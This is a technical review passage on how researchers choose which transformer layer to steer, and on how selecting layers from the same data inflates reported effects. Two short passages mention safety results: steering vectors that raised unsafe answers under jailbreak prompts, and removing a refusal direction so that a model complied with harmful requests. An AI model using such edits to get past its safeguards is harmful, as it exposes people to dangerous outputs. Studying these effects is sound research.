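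Equal percentages do not guarantee equal disruption either. Shafran and Geva show that the shift in the model's predictions, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately half the square of the product of strength and capacity. If one layer has twice the capacity of another, the same strength shifts the predictions about four times as much. To compare the two layers at equal disruption, a researcher would have to halve the strength in the higher-capacity layer.

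### A formula with two factors

Wang and colleagues combine two of these ideas in one formula. They propose that steering at layer L works in proportion to how readable the concept is there and how many layers remain:

steer(L) ∝ max(0, probe(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

Here probe(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, L_max is the number of the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds. The predicted effect is zero if accuracy is below θ or if no more than τ layers remain after layer L.

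The following example uses invented accuracies for a model whose last layer is 27, with τ = 0:

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Layers left | Score if θ = 0.40 | Score if θ = 0.54 | Score if θ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.530 | 9 | 1.170 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.555 | 7 | 1.085 | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| 23 | 0.560 | 4 | 0.640 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 27 | 0.565 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With θ = 0.54, the score at layer 20 is (0.555 − 0.54) × 7 = 0.105, the highest in its column. The last layer has the best probe accuracy but scores zero because no layers come after it. Lowering θ to 0.40 moves the prediction to layer 18, and raising it to 0.55 moves it to layer 23.

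Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model by searching for values that reproduced its steering peak:

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted layer | Measured layer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

The small errors are weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can easily match one peak. In Qwen2.5-Omni, θ = 0.54 is above the probe's accuracy at every layer before 20, so those layers all score zero. In Phi-4, τ = 14 rules out every layer after 16. In both models, the search placed a cut-off right next to the peak it was meant to explain. A real test would fit θ and τ on some models and use them to predict the peaks of others.

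No choice of thresholds can eliminate the error in MiniCPM, because the formula can never predict a steering peak after the read-best layer. Probe accuracy is no higher in those later layers, and fewer layers remain. MiniCPM's probe peaked at layer 10, so the prediction had to be wrong by at least 9 layers. MiniCPM's steering peak may be mostly noise, but the same problem arises in Sadeghi and Becker's three text models, where steering for sentiment always peaked after the read-best layer.

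Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a minimum depth below which edits do not work. Output alignment may be what changes with depth, since it can keep improving after probe accuracy has levelled off. The number of remaining layers measures only how much computation follows an edit, while the Jacobian measures how that computation transforms the edit.

### Telling a poor site from a poor direction

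When a steering vector fails at a layer, either no vector would have worked there or the researcher chose a bad one. Training a vector at each layer helps to distinguish the two cases. If the trained vector works where the difference-of-means vector fails, the layer is usable and the direction was the problem. If both fail, the layer is probably a poor site for adding a fixed vector.

Sinii and colleagues used this method for mathematical reasoning in the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, with the model sampling its answers at random according to its own probabilities:

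| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No edit | 14.3% |
| Trained vector at layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Trained vector at layer 16 (the best) | 40.1% |
| Trained vector at layer 22 | 35.5% |
| Trained vector at layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Trained vector at layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Trained vector at layer 25 | 38.2% |
| Trained vector at layer 27 (the last) | 29.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% |

Every layer except 23, 24 and 27 reached at least 35%, which is 70% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Layer 0 is therefore a workable site for this task, although a difference-of-means vector often has no effect that early. The dip at layers 23 and 24 looks like a problem with the site, and Sinii and colleagues trace it to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. Direction mattered even at good sites. Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones,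 and neither matched the original's score.

Part of the improvement comes from making the model's word choices less random. The unedited model scored 24.8% when it always picked the most likely token. The vectors at layers 23 and 24 produced lower scores than that.

Sinii and colleagues describe each trained vector's score as an upper bound on what a linear edit can achieve at that layer, but it is only the best result that training found. A low score may therefore also mean that training missed a better vector. A high score doesn't show that the layer normally handles the concept, since training may find an unrelated shortcut, such as starting every answer with "To". For sentiment, a researcher could train a vector at every layer and compare its score with that of the difference of means at the same layer. If both scores are low, the layer is the likely problem, but if only the difference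 of means scores low, a better direction may be enough.

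## What can guide the choice of layer besides probe accuracy?

The most direct way to find a layer where an edit works is to make the edit at every layer and measure the result. That can take hundreds of runs, so researchers have also tried rules of thumb and scores computed from activations they already have.

### Sweeping the layers

*Sweep Less, Steer More* sweeps layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model. On multiple-choice questions, a run takes little compute because the model only has to produce one letter. For open-ended text, each run takes 32 full responses, or 3,520 for the sweep, and another model (GPT-4o-mini) scored them for the behaviour and for fluency. The fluency score is needed because a strong push can turn the output into nonsense, which the scoring model may then count as hallucination. Combinations of layer and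 strength that produced more than a few nonsensical responses were excluded before the choice was made.

Even a full sweep does not identify the best layer exactly. On 50 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference in accuracy between many neighbouring layers.

The usual rule is to take the layer with the strongest effect. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) followed this rule for vectors that control tendencies such as power-seeking, steering at layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 30 in Qwen2.5-14B. The vectors also weakened the models' safeguards. Under jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 1.5% to 12.5% in the Llama model and from 9.0% to 26.8% in the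 larger Qwen model. A sweep that records only the target behaviour cannot detect such side effects, so it is worth measuring them at each layer too.

The strongest single shift can also be a poor criterion for a vector that has to work in both directions. Suppose that two layers give these changes in how often a behaviour occurs:

| | Push towards the behaviour | Push away from it | Smaller of the two shifts |
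|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | +0.30 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Layer B | +0.18 | −0.16 | 0.16 |

If steering at layer A produces the largest single shift in a behaviour, but only layer B can both raise and lower the behaviour by a useful amount, ranking layers by the smaller of their upward and downward shifts selects B. This rule works badly when the behaviour almost never or almost always occurs without steering. If it occurs 95% of the time, for example, no layer can raise it by more than 5 percentage points, and the ranking will depend on small, noisy differences.

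### Using the same depth every time

Steering at the middle layer by default avoids the need to test other layers, but how well it works depends on the task. Billa tested it in Gemma-2-2B on five families of prompts with one-token answers: arithmetic, geography, sequences, analogies and word changes such as opposites. Steering at layer 13 of 26 raised the probability of the target token by at most 0.006 in any family, compared with 0.084 to 0.350 at the best layers.

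Steering at a fixed late layer worked much better than steering at the middle layer on the same prompts. Layer 24, the second to last, kept 79% of the best effect for geography, 92% for arithmetic and almost all of it for the other three. The middle layer did worse here because of its depth, not because it was chosen by a fixed rule.

For truthfulness and sentiment, a fixed depth near the middle is a much better choice. Sadeghi and Becker chose a depth of about 0.44 in advance, and their measurements at ten depths let us check that choice. In the five of six combinations of concept and model covered by the shares given earlier, this depth kept 73%, 100% and 100% of the largest effect for truthfulness, and 75% and 76% for sentiment. The layer with the best probe did no better in any of the five.

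One depth will not suit every model, even for the same behaviours. Li and Kasneci selected layers about 40% of the way through Llama and about 65% of the way through the two Qwen models.

### A separability score that does not saturate

*Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by the discriminability index d′, which measures how well the two groups of examples separate along the difference-of-means vector. Each activation has a position on the line through the two group averages. The scale puts the average without the behaviour at −1 and the average with it at +1. If P⁻ and P⁺ are the positions of the two groups, then

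d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √((var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)) / 2)

The numerator is always 2 on this scale, so d′ depends on how tightly each group clusters around its average. For example, d′ is 4 if both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 8 if both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

When the groups have bell-shaped distributions, AUROC is already close to its ceiling in both cases, but d′ keeps growing as the groups move further apart relative to their spread. This means d′ can rank layers with tied probe scores.

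The choice of line also matters, because d′ measures separation along the vector that the researcher will add, not along the direction that classifies best. In the earlier example with two coordinates, probe AUROC was higher at the wrong layer. There d′ is 2, compared with 2.5 at the other layer, where the groups are further apart. However, d′ does not measure what later layers do with the added vector.

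Computing d′ takes no extra runs, because it uses the same activations as the steering vector. For the same reason, chance differences between the groups inflate d′ somewhat, especially when there are few examples. The researcher still has to steer on validation data to choose the steering strength, which takes 5 runs for one layer and 15 for three.

The study steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters towards five behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. For each model and behaviour, it computed what share of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model could be achieved by steering at the layers with the highest d′. When it tried three of these layers, it kept the one that did best on the validation data.

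| Task and activations used for the vector | Median share, top layer | Median share, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The top layer was sometimes a bad choice, although the medians do not show this. Steering Llama towards hallucination at the top layer raised the score on multiple-choice questions from 0.36 to 0.48, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.80. For sycophancy in the same model, the top layer lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82, while the best layer raised it slightly. A high d′ did not guarantee a good choice either. Hallucination was one of the behaviours with the highest d′, yet in all three models it was the behaviour for which the top layer fell furthest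 short of the best one.

The search also left out layers before 10 and after 31, so the results don't show whether d′ would avoid poor layers outside that range. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, give a reason for caution. They tested a similar score, the share D of the total variance along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the groups. For groups of equal size,

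D = d′² / (d′² + 4)

so the two scores rank layers identically if they use the same activations. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a single layer, choosing it by D gave worse results than choosing at random in three of their five models.

Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Nguyen and colleagues used one fixed strength and rescaled every coordinate before computing the score, whereas *Sweep Less, Steer More* tuned the strength at each layer. The studies also tested different models and behaviours. Still, the good results for d′ come from one study and may depend on its set-up.

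### The logit lens as a guide to late layers

Billa's score uses the output matrix instead of separability. For each layer, it is the share of prompts on which the logit lens ranks the correct next token first. Billa reasons that steering near the output works only if the steering vector points towards suitable tokens. The score needs no training or steered runs, and Billa estimates its overhead at about 10% of an ordinary pass over the prompts.

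In Gemma-2-2B, he compared the layer with the highest score against the best of all 26 layers:

| Family | Best layer | Layer chosen | Share of best effect | Target token | Prompts with that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | November | 10 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 9 | 74 |
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | dark | 3 |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | thin | 4 |
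| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | Spanish | 56 |

For geography, the score peaked at layer 25, the last layer, where steering had almost no effect. Billa regards that layer as anomalous, and excluding it changes the choice to layer 22 and raises the share to 100%. This correction needs testing on other models. The score also peaks at the last layer for two of the families in Llama-3.1-8B and three in Mistral-7B, so excluding that layer would change the choice there too.

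Two of the four successes used very few examples. The steering vector is a difference of means, and the mean for the target answer comes from only 3 prompts for analogies and 4 for word changes. Billa warns that fewer than 10 may not give a clean direction.

He also measured the effect by adding the vector to the same prompts without the target answer whose average had helped to define it, and he describes no held-out set. This is probably a smaller problem than the tiny target groups, because each prompt contributes little to an average over several hundred. But the shares measure how well the score finds the best layer for those prompts, not for new ones.

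Much of the score's success may come from choosing late layers. The score was zero for every family up to layer 15, and steering also worked best near the end. Across layers and families, the correlation between the score and the steering effect was 0.78, but the partial correlation with depth held constant was only 0.51. Always using layer 24 would have produced nearly the same results for sequences, analogies and word changes. The logit lens, with the last layer excluded, improved on that rule only for arithmetic and geography.

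A more refined lens, the tuned lens, did not help. It learns a correction for each layer so that the layer's activations better predict the final output. Choosing by its accuracy gave the best layer for geography, but the layers it chose for analogies and sequences had only 8% and 47% of the best layer's effect. For arithmetic, steering at the chosen layer slightly lowered the target's probability. Billa's explanation is that the model doesn't apply this correction to the steering push when it runs, so the uncorrected lens better predicts the push's effect.

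The logit lens score also needs a single correct token for each prompt, which prompts testing sycophancy or corrigibility don't have. For refusal, Billa instead chose layer 13 of 16 based on how separable harmful and harmless requests were. Subtracting the direction there made the model comply with harmful requests. This result supports using separability to choose a layer, but it isn't evidence for using the logit lens.

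### The spread of the differences

Nguyen and colleagues propose a method, TopoSteer, whose score can rank layers in the opposite order from d′. TopoSteer takes the difference between the two activations in each pair of examples. The average of these differences is the steering vector, and the score measures how widely they scatter. To compute it, TopoSteer rescales every coordinate to the same spread, treats each difference as a point, and connects the points with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the total length of the links, and TopoSteer picks the layer with the highest score.

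Suppose the differences are one-dimensional, with values of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 at one layer and 1, 2 and 3 at another. Both layers have an average of 2, so they have the same steering vector. The tree has length 0.2 at the first layer and 2 at the second, so TopoSteer picks the second, where the examples agree less. Adding 5 to every difference would leave both lengths unchanged, so the size of the average difference affects the score only through the rescaling step.

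It is not obvious why disagreement between examples should make a layer better for steering. Nguyen and colleagues prove that greater variation within the groups lengthens the tree and lowers D, but their theorem does not cover the steering effect, so the case for TopoSteer depends on its results.

They built vectors from about 700 pairs for each of six persona traits, such as conscientiousness, and tested them on 100 other examples. The outcome is the probability of the answer that fits the trait. These are the averages over five models when steering one layer:

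| Way of choosing the layer | Average probability |
|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| D (separability) | 76.5% |
| Random choice | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to equal length | 79.2% |

LayerNavigator is an earlier method that adds to D a measure of how closely the differences point in the same direction. The last row has a higher average than LayerNavigator almost entirely because of Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, the two averages differ by 0.1 points.

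The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, which cover five models and one, two or three steered layers. That count is correct only for the version that scales the differences to equal length. The main version won 7, lost 7 and tied 1. To justify the method, the paper criticises earlier scores for ignoring how long the differences are, but the better version discards that information too.

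TopoSteer needs matched pairs but no steered runs. Nguyen and colleagues also compared it with a method that learns from steering tests which layers suit each prompt. The learned method averaged 81.3% over one, two and three steered layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long to run.

### A different layer for each prompt

The learned method extends an idea from Gadgil and colleagues, who question whether one layer can suit every prompt. For each prompt, they measured steerability, the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength. The layer with the steepest slope varied widely between prompts. On average, it was 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen-1.5-14B, which has 40.

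Using each prompt's own best layer raised steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper bounds, because finding the best layer requires trying every layer on that prompt. To choose a layer in advance, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicts the best one from a numerical summary of the prompt, produced by a separate embedding model.

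The predictor achieved only part of the possible gain:

| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Prompts steered the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.259 | 1.502 (+19%) | 75.4% → 84.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.493 | 1.675 (+12%) | 83.3% → 85.4% |

Steerability was still 12% to 47% higher than with the fixed layer when Gadgil and colleagues added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The predictor had not been trained on this added text.

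Improving the vector helped more than improving the choice of layer. A method that computes a separate steering vector for each prompt reached a steerability of 2.098 in Llama and 1.888 in Qwen at a fixed layer. Both values are higher than those for difference-of-means vectors at the predicted layers.

Training the predictor takes less than a minute, but producing its training labels takes a lot of compute. In Llama, measuring 32 layers at six non-zero strengths, plus one unsteered pass, takes 193 passes per prompt, or about 77,000 passes for one behaviour with 400 training prompts. Gadgil and colleagues point out that their fixed-layer baseline needs the same sweep over layers and strengths. Someone who has already run the sweep can therefore add the predictor with little extra compute, but the predictor does not remove the need for the sweep.

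### What a prompt changes

An instruction in the prompt can also change a model's behaviour, and the layers where it acts may indicate where to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had models write responses under an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy. They then ran the same response through the model with and without the instruction. For each token of the response, the accumulated change at layer l is

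Δ_l = h_l(with instruction) − h_l(without instruction)

To find what layer l adds, they gave it the response's activations from the instructed run but replaced the instruction tokens' activations with ones from an ordinary run. They defined the layer's local contribution as the resulting drop in the change.

The local contributions show where the model stops using the instruction. If later layers take little more from it, adding one vector at that depth could in principle reproduce most of the prompt's effect. Heyman and Vandeputte compared this depth with the layers Chen and colleagues selected in 2025 for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the selected layer was either the last one with a high local contribution or the one right after it. The accumulated change also began to level off near that layer.

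The match in 8 of 9 comparisons is promising but weaker evidence than it appears. Within each model, the curves were very similar for all three traits, so the nine comparisons are closer to three independent cases. Chen and colleagues had not tested one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, so its three comparisons seem to rest on Heyman and Vandeputte's own choice of layer 16. The rule also accepts either of two neighbouring layers and doesn't specify how large a contribution must be to count as high.

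The profile requires only a few ordinary passes over each response and no steered runs, but it needs an instruction that reliably produces the behaviour. Agreement with an earlier choice of layer doesn't show how much better that layer is than the others. Measuring that would take a sweep.

### Costs and evidence compared

With any of these methods, the researcher still needs a confirmation set of examples to use only once, after fixing every choice, to estimate the final effect. For methods that involve a sweep, the run counts below assume 22 layers and five strengths.

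| Method | Data needed | Steered runs to choose the layer | Evidence | Reason to keep a confirmation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sweep | Examples for the vector and validation prompts | 110 | Measures the effect itself, with noise | The winning layer may owe part of its score to luck |
| Fixed depth | None | 0 | Good near the middle for truthfulness and sentiment, poor there for one-token answers | The researcher usually still tunes the strength |
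| d′ | Examples for the vector and validation prompts | 5 for one layer, 15 for three, including strength | Median of 83% or 97% of the best gain on multiple choice, but an equivalent score did no better than chance in another study | Validation results determine the strength and the pick among three layers |
| Logit lens | Prompts with a one-token answer | 0 | At least 99.7% of the best effect in four of five families, 0.1% in the fifth | Billa tested vectors on prompts that had helped to build them |
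| TopoSteer | Matched pairs | 0 | 7 wins, 7 losses and 1 tie against LayerNavigator | The pairs used for the vector cannot show its effect on new prompts |
| Layer predicted for each prompt | Hundreds of prompts for each behaviour | A full sweep on every training prompt | 12% to 19% more steerability than a fixed layer | The predictor may fit its training prompts too closely |
| Prompt profile | An instruction that produces the behaviour | 0 | Matched the layer already in use in 8 of 9 cases | The profile does not measure the effect of steering |

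## How does choosing a layer on probe results bias the causal claim?

Suppose a sentiment probe scores highest at layer 14, and a researcher steers the model at that layer and reports that the tone of its answers shifted by 0.15. If the researcher used the same examples to choose the layer and to measure the shift, that figure is probably inflated. How much depends on how the errors in the probe score and the measured shift are related. Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier because they also have to choose where to look among many noisy sites.

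### Double dipping

An fMRI scan measures activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. To study how the brain responds to faces, a researcher may pick the voxels that respond most to faces and report their average response. If both steps use the same scans, the average will be too high, because the researcher will have picked some voxels whose measured response was high by chance.

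Suppose 10,000 voxels do not respond to faces, so their measured responses are pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 230 of the responses will exceed 2, and those will average about 2.4. In a second scan, the same 230 voxels would average about 0.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) defined double dipping as using one dataset both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. They objected to selection only when the reported result would depend on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect.

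For layers, the condition can be written out. Let A_l be the probe's measured accuracy at layer l and B_l the measured steering effect there:

A_l = a_l + u_l

B_l = b_l + e_l

Here a_l and b_l are the true values, which unlimited data would give, and u_l and e_l are errors that average zero at any fixed layer. The researcher chooses the layer k with the highest A_l and reports B_k, whose average error is the mean of e_k. If the errors in A are independent of the errors in B, the choice of k is also independent of the errors in B, so the mean of e_k stays at zero and selection causes no bias.

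The condition concerns errors, not true values, so probe accuracy may be high at exactly the layers where steering works without creating bias. The guarantee covers only the chosen layer. If steering barely works at the layer chosen from probe results, an independent test will correctly show a small effect there, but it won't show that another layer would have done better.

Using different examples for the two steps does not always make the errors independent. Two sets of prompts written from the same template, or two sets of recordings from the same four people, can share quirks.

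### The best of 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about a label, and a researcher tests a probe at each layer on 100 balanced examples. The true accuracy is 0.5 at every layer, and the standard error of each measurement is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 0.05. If the errors at different layers are independent, the highest of the 32 measured accuracies will be about 2.07 standard errors above 0.5 on average, so the best layer will appear to have an accuracy of about 0.60.

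Real layers are far from independent, since each one passes its residual stream to the next and all of them process the same examples. An easy set of test examples raises every layer's score together, which does not help one layer to beat another. Only the part of the error that differs between layers can affect the choice. If every pair of layers has errors correlated at ρ, the expected inflation is

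2.07 * σ * √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard error at one layer. With ρ = 0.9, the last factor is 0.32 and the best accuracy averages about 0.53.

| Test examples | Best of 32 layers, independent errors | Best of 32 layers, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 1,600 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Halving the inflation requires four times as many examples. Using a single correlation for all pairs of layers is a simplification, because neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones.

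Choosing the best-scoring layer also invalidates the usual significance test. With 100 examples, an accuracy of about 0.58 is significant at the 5% level for one layer fixed in advance. If 32 layers are independent, there is an 81% probability that at least one reaches that accuracy by chance. If the correlation between layers is 0.9, the probability is about 15%, still three times the stated rate.

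Selection inflates the chosen layer's probe score less when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because noise then rarely decides which layer is chosen. For two layers with independent standard errors of 0.05, the chosen layer's score is too high by 0.028 on average if the layers are truly tied, by 0.010 if one is better by 0.10, and by less than 0.001 if one is better by 0.20. For a given amount of noise, selection therefore inflates scores most when probe scores vary little across layers, which is common.

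### From probe luck to the steering effect

A researcher who steers at the read-best layer selects on probe accuracy but reports a steering effect. Luck carries over from one to the other only if their errors are correlated. Let r be that correlation, and let z_l be the probe's error at layer l, divided by its standard error. The error in the steering effect is then

e_l = σ * (r * z_l + √(1 − r²) * n_l)

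where σ is now the standard error of the steering effect and n_l is noise unrelated to the probe. If all 32 layers are truly equal and their errors are independent, z_l averages 2.07 at the chosen layer and n_l averages zero. The expected inflation is therefore

r * σ * 2.07

For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.04, this is 0.041.

| r | Inflation, independent layers | Inflation, layers correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
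| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.026 |

An inflation of 0.041 would matter in practice because it is as large as the peak effect for sadness (+0.040) in Wang and colleagues' sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni.

The last row of the table also describes an effect sweep, where the researcher selects on the steering effect itself. A sweep usually involves more options, such as the 110 combinations of layer and strength in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. If every combination had a true accuracy of 80% and was tested on 50 questions, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 14 percentage points if the errors were independent, and by about 5 points if they were correlated at 0.9. An effect sweep is therefore more exposed to double dipping than a probe ranking, even though it uses the right criterion.

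A positive r arises most easily when the researcher scores the probe and tests the edit on the same prompts. If some of those prompts happen to express sentiment in a form that layer 14 handles especially well, the probe will score high at layer 14, and steering there may also look unusually effective. But r can also be negative. Prompts that are already strongly positive are easy for a probe to classify, but an edit towards positivity can't make them much more positive. In that case, choosing the layer by probe accuracy would make the reported effect too small.

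The probe and the steering vector are often built from the same labelled texts, so a lucky sample may give layer 14 both an accurate probe and a good vector. Testing that vector on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its effect, but the estimate may be too high for a layer 14 vector built from other texts.

### What happens to the causal claim

The most direct result of double dipping is an inflated effect. Suppose that steering truly shifts the tone by 0.10 at every layer, and that a sweep reports the largest of 32 independent results, each with a standard error of 0.04. The reported shift will average 0.18. The usual 95% confidence interval, which assumes the layer was fixed in advance, will contain the true value only about 44% of the time. A second team that tests the same layer will probably find a shift near 0.10 and may wrongly conclude that the result failed to replicate.

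Choosing a layer from probe results can also hide a real effect. A researcher who edits only the layer where the probe performs best and finds no effect may wrongly conclude that the model does not use the concept. An edit may work well at another layer, as it did for sequences in Billa's tests. Fresh test data would not correct this error, because the error comes from the criterion used to choose the layer.

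Comparisons between methods are a further casualty. Suppose two steering methods have these true effects:

| | Layer 14 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Method B | 0.12 | 0.20 |

If two methods are equally good at their own best layers, a researcher who compares them at layer 14 because it suits method A would still find A better, say by 0.08. A comparison with a random direction used as a control can be biased in a similar way. If the researcher chooses the layer where the concept's measured effect is largest and reuses that data to report the effect, the result includes the chance variation that helped that layer get chosen. The control's result has no such boost, so the difference between them is too large even when both edits use the same layer and strength.

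Claims about where a signal peaks are the most fragile, especially when probe scores vary little across layers. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to detect tokens that a model predicts worse than its own confidence suggests. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the best layer was layer 8 under one protocol (correlation 0.288) and layer 11 under another (0.282). These results seem to put the peak in different places, but the scores differ by only 0.006.

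The search rules can also affect which layer is chosen. Carmichael's standard protocol searched only the first 80% of the network, and included a later layer only if it ranked first in a preliminary sweep. All four sizes of GPT-2 then peaked between 67% and 75% of depth. The 80% limit may explain part of this apparent regularity across the model family.

A successful edit at the selected layer shows that changing the residual stream there changes the output. Without tests at other layers, it does not support the claim about location, because the same edit might work equally well at many of them.

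### When the probe that sets the edit also scores it

The tightest form of circularity arises when the researcher uses one probe both to decide how hard to push and to judge whether the push worked. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, present a probe for steering and report, among other results, a success rate measured in this way. RAPTOR is a logistic probe, which turns a raw score g(h) = w · h + b into a probability. Its weights w, scaled to length 1, serve as the steering vector, and the strength of the push is

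α = (g_0 − g(h)) / ‖w‖

where g_0 is the raw score that corresponds to a target probability. For a target of 0.9999, g_0 is 9.21. If an activation starts with a score of −2 and w has length 1.5, then α is 7.47. The push adds 7.47 × 1.5, or 11.21, to the score, which brings it to exactly 9.21.

The formula therefore guarantees that the edited activation reaches the target. Gao and colleagues count a case as a success if the probe's final probability is at least 0.9999 when steering towards the concept, or at most 0.0001 when steering away from it. The success rate was 1.000 in all eight combinations of dataset and direction. A probe trained on random labels would also achieve 1.000, because the formula works for any non-zero w.

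Between 17% and 46% of the cases, depending on the dataset and direction, counted as successes without any edit because they were already in the target region. More test data would not make this success rate informative, because the rate measures the formula and not the model's behaviour.

The median push had a length between 3.6 and 12.4, but the largest reached 249. A push that large would still count as a success on the probe even if it ruined the output.

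Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the probe's target does not guarantee good output, and they tested the generated text separately. They steered sentiment on 100 neutral prompts about films, with three random seeds each. They then had a language model remove invalid outputs and score the rest for sentiment, quality and naturalness, without telling it which method had produced each text. RAPTOR shifted sentiment more than an earlier method called GCS, with comparable quality and naturalness.

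This second test avoids the circularity because the judge reads the text instead of the edited activation. However, it compares the methods only on cases where the outputs were valid, so it does not count failures where an edit breaks the text. It also covers only one concept, so the perfect success rates for hate speech, sarcasm and factual statements lack this support.

### How large is the bias in practice?

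Three studies give some idea of how much the choice of layer can inflate results. They measured probe scores, not steering effects, so their figures don't apply directly to a causal claim. They show how much chance could inflate the selected layer's probe score. How much of that inflation carries over to the steering effect depends on r.

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) studied models that process EEG, recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. They probed trained and untrained versions of six models, five public and one their own, on three datasets, which gave 36 combinations. One dataset concerns Alzheimer's disease, and two concern motor imagery, in which people imagine moving a part of the body.

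For each combination, they trained a probe at every stage of the model and chose a stage in two ways: by its score on validation data and by its score on the test data. They then compared the two test scores:

penalty = (highest test score at any stage) − (test score at the stage chosen on validation data)

The penalty averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in the worst case. It cannot be negative, because no stage can score above the highest test score, so the size of the average is informative but its sign is not.

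The penalty was spread very unevenly across the 36 combinations. It rounded to 0.000 in 10 of them, and the median was 0.017. Four combinations, all on the Alzheimer's data, accounted for more than half of the total penalty.

The penalty of 0.034 is also probably larger than the inflation from double dipping alone. Double dipping inflates the highest test score through luck, but the penalty also includes any loss from choosing a worse stage on the validation data. If stage 3 is truly the best but a small validation set happens to favour stage 9, the score at stage 9 will be lower because that stage is actually worse.

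Choosing the stage using test data changed conclusions as well as scores. Jeon and colleagues wanted to know whether an intermediate stage was easier to read than the model's output stage. The output stage is one of the candidates, so the highest test score can't be lower than the output stage's score, and the comparison can only favor an intermediate stage or end in a tie.

When the stage was selected on validation data, the result reversed in 9 of the 36 combinations, with the chosen stage scoring more than 0.01 below the output. In a model called LuMamba, an apparent lead of 0.006 on the Alzheimer's data became a deficit of 0.139. The stage just before the output had the highest test score, but the validation data favoured an early stage, so the apparent location of the signal moved across most of the network.

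An intermediate stage kept a real lead in 11 combinations. The largest lead, 0.202, came from the team's own model on one of the motor imagery datasets, where both selection methods picked the same stage. But the untrained version had a lead of 0.183 at its chosen stage, so even with the layer selected correctly, most of the lead came from the architecture rather than from anything the model learned.

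The penalties were much smaller in the study of spelling by Acharya and colleagues. They probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models, with 800 examples for each task. They divided the examples into three parts and chose the layer for each part from the accuracies on the other two. Reporting the best layer's accuracy instead gave results 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

These values are about what the earlier formula predicts. At 80% accuracy, 800 examples give a standard error of 0.014. For 12 tied layers, the expected inflation is 0.023 if their errors are independent and 0.007 if they are correlated at 0.9. Acharya and colleagues point out that the probes that helped choose the layer for one part had trained partly on that same part. The true inflation may therefore be somewhat larger than the study measured.

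They also decided in advance that inflation would count as a problem only if it exceeded 0.03 and grew with the depth of the model. Their early runs had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances to get a high score by chance. They later probed 12 layers in every model to remove this difference, and the inflation did not grow with depth.

Carmichael gives a less direct figure, the gap in score among the top three layers of each model, which was always less than 0.015 and in some models less than 0.001. Carmichael treats this as a limit on how much selection could have inflated the scores. But a small gap only shows that the choice among the leading layers hardly matters, and doesn't show that their scores are accurate. In the example of 32 independent layers at chance, the three highest accuracies would average about 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57, which are within 0.04 of one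 another but all at least 0.07 too high.

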